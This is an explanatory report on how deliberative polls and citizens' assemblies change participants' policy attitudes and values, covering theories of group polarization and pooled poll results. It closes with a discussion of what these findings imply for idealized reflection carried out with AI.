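# How structured deliberation changes people's views and values: evidence from deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, and what it implies for reflection run by AI

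## What deliberative polls measure and why they bear on idealized reflection

Researchers use a deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it, decent information and a chance to talk it over. They survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together for a weekend to discuss the issue and question experts, and then give them the same survey again in private. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. The first poll, on what Britain should do about crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports a total of more than 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

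Deliberative polls are a kind of minipublic, a small group of citizens, picked wholly or partly by lot, who deliberate on a public question. Political scientists study them mainly for what they can do for democracy. They also bear on the philosophical question of what people would value if they knew more and thought longer. That question has become more practical now that some writers propose to let AI systems do part of the thinking.

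### Why ordinary polls fell short

The pollster George Gallup hoped that newspapers, radio and polls would give the nation something like a New England town meeting. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell argue in *Considered Opinions*, their account of the Manchester poll, that this failed mostly because few respondents have thought much about the questions they answer. The political scientist Philip Converse had compared the same people's answers to a question asked twice, two years apart. The pattern looked roughly as if a small group kept the same opinions while a much larger group answered at random. Converse called such answers "non-attitudes".

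Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that people use shortcuts to reach the same preferences they would have if they were well informed. Others make the weaker claim that many individuals get it wrong but their errors cancel out, so public opinion as a whole looks the same as it would if everyone knew more. A deliberative poll can test both claims. If the shortcuts work, people should hardly change their minds once informed. If the errors cancel out, individuals should change their minds but the overall distribution of opinion should stay the same.

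### The procedure

For the Manchester poll, the researchers drew forty parliamentary constituencies at random, then one polling district in each, then names from the electoral register. Interviewers questioned 869 people, a response rate of 74 per cent, and invited them to a weekend in Manchester a few weeks later. Organisers offered a good hotel, £50 and the chance to question politicians on television, and kept phoning people who hesitated. The 301 who came differed significantly from those who stayed at home on only 14 of 102 survey items, though they knew somewhat more about law and politics beforehand.

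Before the weekend, participants received a briefing booklet that set out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. The weekend's sessions took a little over eleven hours in total. On Friday evening, participants spent 45 minutes on a welcome and a short documentary. On Saturday, they talked in small groups for three and a half hours, questioned panels of experts for three hours, and returned to their groups for another hour. On Sunday, they questioned members of parliament from the three main parties for two hours and met in their groups for a final hour. Then they filled in the same questionnaire as before.

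Several design features are meant to limit social pressure. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so most participants meet a wider range of views than they would among friends. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe moderators who draw out the shy, restrain the talkative and make sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. The groups do not reach a verdict and have to agree only on which questions to ask the experts. Participants complete the final questionnaire confidentially.

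Deliberative polls begin to affect participants before the event, because people start following news on the topic and discussing it at home once they are invited. A poll before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro included an extra survey on arrival to separate this phase from the weekend itself. Fishkin and Luskin report that supporters and opponents of the euro had each spent the preceding weeks learning facts that favoured their own side. During the weekend, each camp learned facts it had previously avoided. This is only one poll, but it suggests that organized discussion differs in kind from simply paying more attention.

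### Assemblies and juries

Like deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries select people by lot and give them experts to question, but they take longer and end in a joint decision. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD study. It covers events that public authorities commissioned, and only six of them count as citizens' assemblies.

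| Format | Average size | Average meeting time | First to last meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days | one weekend or similar | Individual survey answers, before and after |
| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations, usually by majority vote |

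The names organisers give these events don't always match the categories in the table. Česnulaitytė reclassified five "citizens' assemblies" in Britain and Canada as juries because of their size and length.

The joint decision is the difference that matters most for studying how reflection changes minds. Grönlund and Setälä, in *Deliberative mini-publics*, note that assemblies normally take a public vote on their recommendations, while juries work towards a written statement that all members or a majority accept. Consensus conferences, a small Danish format, usually require everyone to agree. If members of such a body end up closer together, it may be partly because they were asked to agree. Fishkin left group decisions out of the deliberative poll because he worried about this kind of group pressure.

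An advantage of assemblies, though, is that their members have months in which to ask for more evidence or other experts when they feel something is missing. Participants in a deliberative poll choose their questions but otherwise follow a set programme. An assembly is therefore closer to long, open-ended reflection, while a deliberative poll measures more cleanly how each person's views changed.

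### Beliefs, policy attitudes and values

A person's view on whether courts should send more offenders to prison is a policy attitude, meaning how strongly they favour or oppose a particular proposal. It rests partly on beliefs about facts, such as how many people the country already locks up, and on more debatable beliefs about cause and effect, such as whether prison turns people into hardened criminals. It also rests on values, which are general and fairly stable views of what matters, such as the conviction that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that the state's first duty is to keep people safe.

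In Manchester, participants changed both their beliefs and their policy attitudes. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent. Agreement that prison hardens criminals rose slightly, from 3.35 to 3.48 on a five-point scale. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, a large shift for an average on such a scale. Large majorities still wanted the death penalty back. Luskin and colleagues describe the overall change as a move from harsh views to somewhat less harsh ones.

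None of this requires a change in values. Someone who cares above all about public safety can turn against prison after hearing that it costs a great deal and may produce more crime. Someone else can move the same distance on the scale because they no longer think offenders deserve harsh treatment. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask about values separately, both before and after deliberation. In Manchester, the site of the first deliberative poll, they asked only before because they expected values to change little, so the results cannot show whether anybody's values changed.

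Some of its questions are hard to classify as being about either policy or values. Participants became more willing to risk letting guilty people go free rather than risk convicting innocent people. The researchers counted this as a policy preference, but it looks a lot like a judgment about which wrong is worse. The researchers also suspected that new facts were only part of the cause, since experts had asked participants to imagine being falsely accused, which many may rarely have done.

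During deliberation, people's beliefs about a group can even become harsher while their policy views become softer. In a 2007 poll in Bulgaria on policy towards the Roma minority, the share of participants who wanted the Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent, according to Stanford University's figures, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60 to 69 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake to infer either beliefs or policy views from the other.

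### The full-consideration attitude

Deliberative polls rest on an idea that researchers call the full-consideration attitude, which is the attitude a person would hold on an issue with unlimited information and reflection. By definition, it is the attitude that best fits the person's own values and interests. If *A* is someone's present attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, and *A\** is their full-consideration attitude, then good deliberation ought to shrink the distance |*A* − *A\**|.

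Nobody can measure *A\**, because nobody has unlimited information or time, and a person who happened to reach it would have no way of knowing. Suppose a participant moves from 0.7 to 0.5 over a weekend. If *A\** is 0.4, the discussion has helped, because the distance has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, but if *A\** is 0.8, it has misled the participant, because the distance has grown from 0.1 to 0.3. We can't tell from the two questionnaires which of these happened, because the answers are the same in both cases.

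This limits what a poll can establish. Stanford University describes the changes as "the conclusions the public would reach" with more opportunity to become informed and engaged. That claim is testable, and can have good evidence behind it, if it means what a similar public would say after a similar weekend, but it goes beyond the data if it means where people would end up after thinking for as long as it takes. Luskin and colleagues are more careful and speak of "some glimpse of a hypothetical public". The definition of *A\** adds a further difficulty because it depends on the values a person has, so if long reflection changes those values, *A\** changes too.

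### Net change, gross change and control groups

Net change is the shift in a group's average view. Gross change is the average size of the individual shifts, regardless of direction. For example, four people's support for a policy, again from 0 to 1, might start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the first two swap positions after discussion, and so do the last two, their support becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Everyone has moved by 0.2, so gross change is 0.2, but the average is still 0.5, so net change is zero. The spread of views is also unchanged. If all four had instead moved up by 0.1, net and gross change would both be 0.1.

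Real cases come close to this. In Manchester, average support for the death penalty hardly moved, from 3.80 to 3.79, yet only 58 per cent of participants gave the same answer before and after the weekend. The average on whether to end the presumption of innocence changed just as little, and only 45 per cent repeated their answer. The averages alone don't show these individual changes.

Some of the gross change must be noise rather than the product of reflection, because Converse found that people give different answers at different times with no deliberation in between. News during the weeks between the two surveys may also explain the net change, since it could have shifted everybody's views, including those of people who never attended the event.

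A control group, which is a separate random sample that answers the survey but does not deliberate, helps with both uncertainties. If support for a policy rises by ten points among participants and by four points among the controls over the same weeks, the better estimate of deliberation's effect is six points. Some polls survey the control group only at the end, which is enough to detect an outside influence on the average. To learn how much individual answers vary on their own, researchers have to question the same controls twice. Luskin and colleagues compared the Manchester participants only with their own earlier answers, so their figures are subject to both uncertainties. Several other polls, including America in One Room, a national poll in the United States, added separate samples.

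Even with a control group, the comparison is slightly uneven, because participants have chosen to attend and the control sample includes people who would have refused. A control group also can't show which part of the weekend changed people's views. Fishkin and Luskin list the briefing materials, the moderators, the mix of people and the weeks of anticipation as possible causes, but they had not yet separated their effects.

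### The link to idealized reflection

Idealized reflection is a real or imagined process meant to show what people would value if they knew more and thought longer and better. Some philosophers give its outcome authority over what people should aim for now. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, resists this, arguing that a person cannot forever try to approximate an ideal self and has to do some of the creating now. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein) said he fears that humanity will otherwise lock in its present values, which he regards as a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. *The Long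 (Self-)Correction* is more doubtful about reflection as a remedy. It argues that humans' main problem is not a shortage of time to think, and that AI systems that help people think, or think for them, may not fix that main problem.

Nobody has observed the process these arguments describe, but a weekend of organized discussion is one of the few observable things that resemble it. Ordinary people get more information than usual, hear the other side, have time to think, and report their views before and after. Fishkin and Luskin themselves compare the deliberative poll to the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their own place in society, and they propose replacing such thought experiments with real ones. In 2005 they allowed that new technologies might one day substitute for dialogue with other people, though they knew of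 no way to get the same qualities without it. The resemblance is limited because the discussion lasts eleven hours rather than years, and most of the questions concern particular policies. Still, a forecast of where long reflection would lead should at least be consistent with what happens in these shorter deliberations.

So it matters whether people's views moved in a direction that an observer could have predicted, whether groups moved further towards the side they already leaned to (group polarization) or back towards the middle, and whether their members became more alike. It also matters whether people who left with a different opinion about prisons or immigration had changed what they cared about, or only their judgment of what would serve it.

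## What theories of discussion predict

Researchers had firm expectations about how discussion affects people's opinions well before there were enough deliberative polls to test them. These expectations conflict because each assumes a different reason why people change their minds in discussion.

### Group polarization

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) argues that discussion tends to push both a group's position and its members' private opinions further towards the side the group already favoured. His theory predicts that people who mildly oppose a minimum wage will oppose it more strongly after discussing it with each other. The resulting view is more extreme relative to where the group began, but may still be moderate by the standards of the wider public.

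The idea of group polarization comes from experiments on risk. For a 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, J.A.F. Stoner asked management students how much risk people should take in a dozen situations, such as leaving a secure job for a new company that might fail. The students answered alone, agreed on an answer in a group, and then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups tended to choose more risk than their members had favoured beforehand. Of the final private answers, 39 per cent had moved towards risk and 16 per cent towards caution. Other researchers later found that groups reliably became more cautious on some questions, such as whether to get married. Groups seemed to move further in the direction they already leaned, and to move most when they leaned heavily.

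Sunstein's main explanation is that the group starts with more arguments for one side than the other. Suppose that six people each know two arguments for a policy and one against, and that no two of them know the same ones. Before they talk, each knows one more argument for the policy than against it. Afterwards they all know twelve for and six against, so each can reasonably support the policy more strongly. Their views should also be closer together, since they have all heard the same arguments. The effect should be weaker on old controversies, because everyone has already heard most of the arguments.

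He also points to social comparison. People like to think of themselves as bold or committed to a cause, but they can't tell what counts as bold until they hear where others stand. Someone who learns that their daring answer was only average may take a more extreme position. In one experiment, people who learned each other's positions without any discussion shifted about half as far as people who talked. That fits social comparison, but Sunstein admits that other people's positions are also evidence, so the participants may have been trying to get the answer right.

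Under group polarization, members gather around a point more extreme than their starting average, whereas conformity would pull them towards that average. Sunstein (2000) gives the example of six people who rate nuclear power from −5 to +5. If four start at +2, one at +1 and one at +3, their average is +2, but he expects the group to end at about +3.

Groups don't always behave like this. When experimenters put three people from one extreme together with three from the other, discussion moved them towards the middle. In similar tests, groups moved most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, and least on public controversies such as capital punishment. Sometimes the topic influences which way a group moves. In a study of punitive damages with about 500 groups, discussion generally raised the award above the median member's starting figure, whether that figure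 was high or low. Sunstein's explanation is that, when the defendant is a company, it is easier to win an argument by saying "we need to send a powerful signal" than by urging restraint.

A deliberative poll removes much of what drives group polarization. Nobody votes, and the mixed groups and briefing booklet supply arguments that a one-sided group would miss. Sunstein accepts that these features should weaken polarization, and he expects balanced material to shrink large majorities, so a poll in which groups don't polarize doesn't refute him. His prediction about people who meet repeatedly matters more for long reflection. He thinks they should keep shifting until their views are more extreme than any member's were at the start. In 2000 he knew of no study that had tested this, and he speculated that new members or new facts eventually stop the process.

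### Motivated reasoning

The argument-pool explanation assumes that people give each argument a fair hearing, which researchers who study motivated reasoning doubt. In *The case for motivated reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguishes two kinds of motive. People with accuracy motives want the right answer and think in the ways that seem best suited to finding it, while people with directional motives want a particular answer and think in the ways most likely to lead to it. Even then, they can believe that answer only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

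If directional motives are strong, balanced information could drive opposing camps further apart. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) tested this on students at Stony Brook University, who read four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly. Students with strong views or good political knowledge still rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, and when asked for their thoughts on these, students mostly listed objections. When students could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from groups they agreed with.

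The students' attitudes then moved apart. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments on affirmative action, differences of opinion grew by about 27 per cent, so two people who began 0.40 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 would typically end about 0.51 apart. Less knowledgeable students mostly didn't polarize. This casts some doubt on the idea that better-informed people will reason their way to agreement, though the students read alone and had no one to argue with.

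Other researchers dispute both the interpretation and the pattern. Rating the other side's arguments as weak doesn't prove a directional motive, since an oncologist who dismisses a report of a herbal cancer cure may be relying on sound knowledge. As for the pattern, Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from a series of randomized trials that people hardly ever move away from the information they receive, and that nearly everyone moves in its direction by about the same amount. Supporters and opponents would then shift together, and the gap between them would stay as wide as before.

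Hostility may explain part of the conflict between these findings. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim (2025) ran two survey experiments on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, with 6,020 people. Democrats and Republicans normally moved in the same direction after reading the same evidence, and often ended closer together. They ended further apart if Kim had first made them feel hostile towards the other party, or if the message contained insults.

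Having to argue a case may also provoke motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found no sign that learning which party backed a ballot proposition distorted how people took in other information about it. In a further experiment, they told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against if they learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12 per cent more likely if they learned it beforehand. None of the experiments had opponents talk face to face, but together they suggest that a civil discussion without assigned sides should provoke less motivated reasoning than a debate.

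Motivated reasoning may also protect some views more than others. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review a distinction between "surface attitudes", such as a view on migration, and the worldviews and identities beneath them, which some psychologists call "attitude roots". More information can change a surface attitude without changing its roots. A conservative, for example, might accept climate policies as a way to protect God's creation without giving up any conservative conviction. If this is right, people in a deliberative poll could change many policy attitudes but few values. Hutmacher and colleagues also note, however, that the links between roots and attitudes may be weaker than psychologists usually assume, and that they differ between people and countries.

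### The better argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal discussion, the "ideal speech situation", in which participants raise and answer every argument, weigh what they hear, and are under no pressure. They change their minds only because of what he called the "forceless force of the better argument", regardless of who made it. Some theorists in this tradition think such a discussion should aim for a consensus based on reasons everyone accepts.

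No real meeting satisfies these conditions, but Neblo derives testable predictions from them in *Change for the Better?*. Discussion should shift opinion towards the better-supported view rather than make each group's existing views more extreme. Age, race and gender should explain less of the disagreement afterwards, because people will have understood how the issue looks to others. Racial hostility should also lose its influence, with people who feel it moving towards those who don't, since meeting halfway would be no improvement.

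Neblo's prediction about ideology is the most relevant to values. Neblo infers from deliberative theory that people's opinions should follow their ideology less closely after discussion, because people who have been asking "what do I prefer?" start to ask "what should we do?" If discussion only supplies facts, opinions should follow ideology more closely, because people on the left and right get better at picking the policies that suit their principles. Researchers can't distinguish these accounts by measuring only the change in average support for a policy. They have to compare how closely people's opinions follow their ideology before and after discussion.

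### Agreement on what the dispute is about

The political theorists Christian List and John Dryzek expect something more modest than consensus. In their view, people who still disagree about the answer may come to agree on what the question is. This matters because of an old problem with voting. Take three people ranking low, medium and high spending on prisons:

- Ann prefers low to medium, and medium to high.
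- Ben prefers medium to high, and high to low.
- Cal prefers high to low, and low to medium.

Low beats medium by two votes to one, medium beats high, and high beats low. Each option loses to another, so there is no stable winner.

The problem arises because Cal ranks the middle option last. Suppose the three talk and come to see the dispute as one about how much to spend. Cal still wants high spending, but now prefers medium to low because medium is closer to high. Medium then beats each alternative by two votes to one. Nobody has changed their first choice, so the average and spread of first choices stay the same.

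Political scientists call rankings like these "single-peaked", because each person has a favourite point on a shared line and likes options less the further they are from it. Researchers can measure the agreement as the largest share of a group whose rankings fit one such line. A high share isn't necessarily a good sign. If a dispute about prisons is partly about cost and partly about what offenders deserve, people who all come to see it as a question of cost may be neglecting the second question. This shared line may also come from whoever wrote the briefing booklet.

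### Social dynamics and weighing the merits

Luskin and colleagues sort these mechanisms into two kinds. The first is "social dynamics", the effects of people seeking approval, avoiding open disagreement and deferring to confident speakers. The researchers expect these effects to make a group's views more alike (homogenization), produce group polarization, and pull the average towards the views that men and better-educated or richer members held at the start (domination). The second is "weighing the merits", which means considering arguments and evidence with an open mind. This should bring people closer to the attitudes they would hold after full consideration.

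Which way deliberation moves people's opinions depends on how everyday life has already shaped them. In one scenario, people live among others who agree with them and choose news that suits them, so their views are more extreme and further apart than they would be after full consideration. Suppose a group's average support for a policy is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but would be 0.65 if everyone had thought the matter through. Good deliberation should lower the average and narrow the spread. Luskin and colleagues doubt that a few days could undo a lifetime of influences, so the average might fall only to 0.75.

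In the other scenario, people have paid little attention to the issue and sit near the middle because they have no reason to be anywhere else. Their average might be 0.55, when it would be 0.7 if they had considered the issue fully. As they learn more, some discover that they strongly favour the policy and others that they oppose it. Good deliberation should then widen the spread of views and might raise the average to 0.6. Someone looking only at the average would call this group polarization, even though the participants are doing what they should.

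So neither convergence nor divergence shows by itself that reflection went well. When a group's members move towards the middle and become more alike, they may have corrected one-sided information, or they may have compromised to avoid conflict. Looking at the average and the spread of views together helps a little. Social pressure and new thinking about a neglected issue should both move the average away from the middle, but social pressure should make members more alike, while new thinking should make them less alike. A lack of change is just as ambiguous. Myers and Mendelberg (2013) note in *Political Deliberation* that people can learn a great deal and find that their original view was right for reasons they hadn't known.

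Luskin and colleagues suggest a rough test that uses many groups. They assume that the outside forces pushing views apart and those holding them near the middle are about equally strong overall. If so, good deliberation should make views converge about half the time and diverge the other half, and should move them towards the extremes about as often as away from them. Strong and regular movement in the directions that social pressure predicts would suggest poor deliberation. The assumption is hard to check because nobody can observe the attitudes people would hold after full consideration. Random changes of mind would also produce a roughly even split, so the test is better at detecting bad deliberation than at confirming good deliberation.

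### Who gets heard

The political scientist Lynn Sanders and the philosopher Iris Marion Young object to the ideal of reasoned discussion. Calm, general, well-ordered argument is a style some people learn at school and at work, and listeners tend to take it as a sign of good sense. Someone who speaks from anger or tells a story about their own life may make an equally good point and get less credit for it. If so, a discussion can follow every rule of reasoned talk and still favour people who already have more power. Sanders adds that participation isn't equal when some kinds of people routinely speak more than others.

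One reply is to widen what counts as deliberation. Many theorists now include testimony, storytelling and emotion, although Myers and Mendelberg note that this remains controversial. Organisers can also change the conditions of discussion. Myers and Mendelberg cite an experiment in which women were much less disadvantaged when they were a large majority in a group that decided by majority vote, or a small minority in a group that had to be unanimous. Sunstein sees a case for letting people of low status talk among themselves before they join a mixed discussion, so that they can develop views that others might otherwise drown out. This increases the risk of group polarization.

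These replies address unequal speaking time better than unequal influence. People may listen politely to everyone and still be persuaded mainly by those they respect, and Neblo warns that prejudice may affect whom they respect. Moderators also can't correct for the assumptions in a briefing by giving everyone a turn. Neblo points out that a "balanced" briefing reflects its writers' assumptions about what the problem is and which solutions are possible.

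Measuring domination by whether a group moves towards its advantaged members' views doesn't settle the matter either. If most people have neglected an issue, better-educated members may simply have thought about it sooner, and the others may move towards their views for good reasons. A group can also move away from its advantaged members' views after a discussion in which those members did most of the talking. To test the objection, researchers need to know who spoke and whose arguments changed minds, as well as where the group's average opinion ended up.

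The table compares the predictions for a group that discusses a single policy.

| Theory | Average view | Spread of views | Extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group polarization, where the group leans one way | Moves further to that side | Shrinks | The group moves towards the nearer extreme |
| Group polarization, where two opposed camps are equal and flexible | Stays near the middle | Shrinks | Members leave both extremes |
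| Motivated reasoning | Changes little if the camps are equal | Grows | Camps move towards opposite extremes |
| Parallel persuasion | Moves with the balance of information | Stays about the same | Depends on the information |
| The better argument | Moves towards the better-supported view | Shrinks, to full agreement in the ideal case | Depends on the arguments |
| Agreement on what the dispute is about | No prediction | No prediction for first choices; rankings fit a shared line | No prediction |
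| Weighing the merits, where outside life has pushed views apart | Moves towards the middle | Shrinks | Members move away from the extremes |
| Weighing the merits, where inattention has kept views near the middle | Moves away from the middle | Grows | More members take strong positions |
| Unequal voice | Moves towards the advantaged members' initial view | No firm prediction | Depends on where those members began |

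## Pooled results on spread and extremity

A single group may polarize or converge because of who happened to be in it, so testing these theories takes many groups. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 deliberative polls in *Deliberative Distortions?* to see how often discussion made the views within a group more alike, more extreme, or closer to those of its advantaged members.

### Three formulas

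The researchers put every policy attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three numbers for each small group on each issue. Here *A₁* and *A₂* are the group's average attitude before and after the poll, and *s₁* and *s₂* are the corresponding standard deviations, which measure how far members typically are from that average.

- **Homogenization:** *H* = *s₁* − *s₂*. It is positive if members became more alike.
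- **Polarization:** *P* = (*A₂* − *A₁*) × *S*, where *S* is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. It is positive if the group moved towards the nearer extreme and negative if it moved the other way, which the researchers call moderation.
- **Domination:** *D* = (*A₂* − *A₁*) × *R*, where *R* is +1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below. It is positive if the group moved in the direction of their initial view.

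Suppose a group's average falls by 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.3, and its better-educated members started at 0.5. *S* is −1, so *P* is +0.1 and the group has polarized. *R* is +1, so *D* is −0.1 and the group has moved away from its better-educated members.

Under the formula for polarization, a group that moves from 0.6 to 0.1 counts as having moderated, even though it ends up closer to an extreme than it began. Shifts that large hardly ever happened in these polls.

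An example with twenty people gives a sense of scale. Four start at 0.6, and two each at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Their average is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.245. Then one person moves from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1 to 0.9. The average stays the same, but both people are now 0.3 from it instead of 0.4, so the sum of the squared distances falls from 1.20 to 1.06. Dividing by twenty and taking the square root gives a new standard deviation of 0.230, so *H* is 0.015.

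### What happened in the 21 polls

The polls took place between 1994 and 2009. Eleven were in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. They covered 139 policy issues, from crime to the future of the British monarchy. The 5,736 participants sat in 372 small groups of about fifteen. Each group discussed only its own poll's issues, which gives 2,601 group-issue pairs.

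| Measure | Share of pairs above zero | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by the better off | 48.5% | 0.000 |
| Domination by better-educated, better-off men | 46.6% | −0.015 |

Members of a group became more alike more often than not, but the average change was smaller than in the example of the twenty people. Groups moved towards the middle slightly more often than towards the nearer extreme. The average shift was −0.022, a little less than if five members of a group of twenty leaned in favour and each moved 0.1 towards neutral.

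Groups also moved away from their advantaged members' initial views slightly more often than towards them. Less-educated members moved 0.023 towards the better educated, who moved 0.057 towards the less educated. Luskin and colleagues also cite Alice Siu's dissertation, which found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same amount of time. That addresses part of the worry about who gets heard, but not whose words influenced others.

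The averages are small even though participants did change their views. Net change, ignoring its direction, averaged 0.092, and gross change averaged 0.203. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", both figures are roughly what would result if 20 per cent of people moved from neutral to "agree", another 20 per cent from neutral to "strongly agree", and 24 per cent from "disagree" to "strongly disagree".

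Groups did not usually both converge and become more extreme, although Sunstein's theory predicts that they will. Groups whose members' views became more alike did tend to become more extreme (a correlation of 0.36), which fits the theory slightly. Some of that correlation may arise only because people near the end of a scale have less room to differ.

### What averages near zero can hide

Although the average is near zero, the group polarized in about 1,180 of the 2,601 pairs, moving further towards the side it already leaned to. If almost every group moved, the figures imply that those moving towards an extreme moved by about 0.08 on average and those moving towards the middle by about 0.10, so most of the movement cancels out in the overall average. Some kinds of issue may reliably polarize people while others reliably moderate them, but Luskin and colleagues leave open what explains the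 variation.

The evidence is also weaker than the total of 2,601 pairs suggests. All the groups in a poll read the same briefing and heard the same experts, so their views on an issue tend to move together. The researchers allow for this in their margins of error, but they could not choose countries and issues at random.

Measurement error is a bigger problem. The unstable answers that Converse found inflate gross change, and they don't fully cancel out in group averages. If fifteen people each move by about 0.2 in random directions, their average will typically shift by about 0.05, more than half of the 0.092 observed.

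Random error can also look like moderation. Suppose a group's real average is 0.5, but by chance it scores 0.55 in the first survey. If it scores 0.5 in the second, it seems to have moved towards the middle. Similarly, if chance exaggerates the initial gap between men and women in a group, they will seem to converge later. The 21-poll analysis compares participants only with their own earlier answers, so it can't separate these effects from those of discussion.

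The researchers, using their own rough test, take the weak overall pattern as a sign that participants were mostly weighing the merits. They suggest that views became slightly more alike and more moderate because life outside the deliberations pushes people apart a little more strongly than inattention keeps them near the middle, and deliberation partly corrects for this.

The explanation can be adjusted to fit the result. If groups had become slightly more extreme and more spread out, the researchers could have said that inattention was a little stronger and that deliberation was correcting for that instead. Only a strong, consistent pattern would have counted against their explanation.

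The result is good evidence that this kind of discussion doesn't routinely make groups more extreme or more alike, but much weaker evidence that participants moved closer to the attitudes they would hold after full consideration. It also may not apply to bodies that vote, because organisers of deliberative polls discourage even a show of hands.

Several of the researchers also have a stake in the method. Fishkin devised it, directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and argues publicly for deliberation, as in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025). Luskin has worked with him on the polls since Manchester. The data are public, so others can check the arithmetic. The stake matters more for how the researchers interpret the results. They call the 59.5 per cent of groups that became more alike "quite close" to half, but someone less invested might describe it as three in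 five.

### Opinion mixing

Averages and standard deviations also miss changes in where people stand relative to each other. Take five people who rate a proposal from 0 to 10:

| Person | Before | After, if all move halfway to the average | After, if some change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bruno | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Chen | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dina | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Emil | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The two "after" columns contain the same five numbers, so their average and spread are identical. In one, everyone has moved slightly towards the centre and kept the same rank. In the other, Chen has become the strongest supporter and Emil has fallen to second.

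Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling opinion mixing. They measure it with a statistic called Kendall's rank correlation, or τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of people:

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. When everyone moves halfway to the average, all ten pairs keep their order and τ is 1. When some people change places, three pairs swap order (Asha and Bruno, Chen and Dina, Chen and Emil) and seven don't, so τ is (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4. A lower τ means more mixing. τ stays at 1 if everyone moves up or down by the same amount, or if they move closer together without changing order.

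The researchers applied this to two online polls organised with Meta. The 2022 poll covered 32 countries and asked how to deal with bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. The 2023 poll covered four countries and was about generative AI. Participants joined up to four small-group sessions, in which software managed the queue of speakers and gave each person up to 45 seconds at a time. Both polls had a randomly assigned control group that answered the surveys twice without being briefed or taking part in discussions.

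| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Deliberation produced more mixing on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people were reconsidering their positions rather than moving together.

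The effect is very consistent, but it isn't large. Among people who answered the same questions twice without deliberating, τ was 0.296, which means that about 35 per cent of pairs swapped places. Deliberation added only two or three swapped pairs in every hundred, so discussion isn't needed to explain most of the reshuffling.

Mixing can also increase just because views bunch together, since small random shifts then change more people's rank. That might explain some of the 2023 result, but it doesn't explain 2022 well, because deliberators' views converged less than the controls' that year and still mixed more.

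Asking people twice was enough to make their views converge, even without deliberation. Among the controls, variance fell on nearly every question. Among the deliberators, it fell on some questions and rose on others, and in 2022 the changes varied about three times as much across questions as they did among the controls.

Much of the homogenization in the 21-poll analysis may therefore have had nothing to do with deliberation. A 6 or 7 per cent fall in variance is a fall of about 3 per cent in the standard deviation. For a group that starts at 0.245, like the twenty people above, that is a drop of 0.007 or 0.008, which is more than half of the average homogenization that Luskin and colleagues found. The surveys were too different for an exact comparison.

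Goyal and colleagues also used a correlation to measure whether people with high scores came down and those with low scores went up. Answers chosen at random both times would give a correlation of about 0.71, because someone who happens to pick 10 the first time can only stay or go down. The correlation was 0.591 for deliberators and 0.582 for controls in 2022, and 0.564 and 0.526 in 2023. So deliberation softened extreme views a little more than repeating the survey did.

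### What was said in the room

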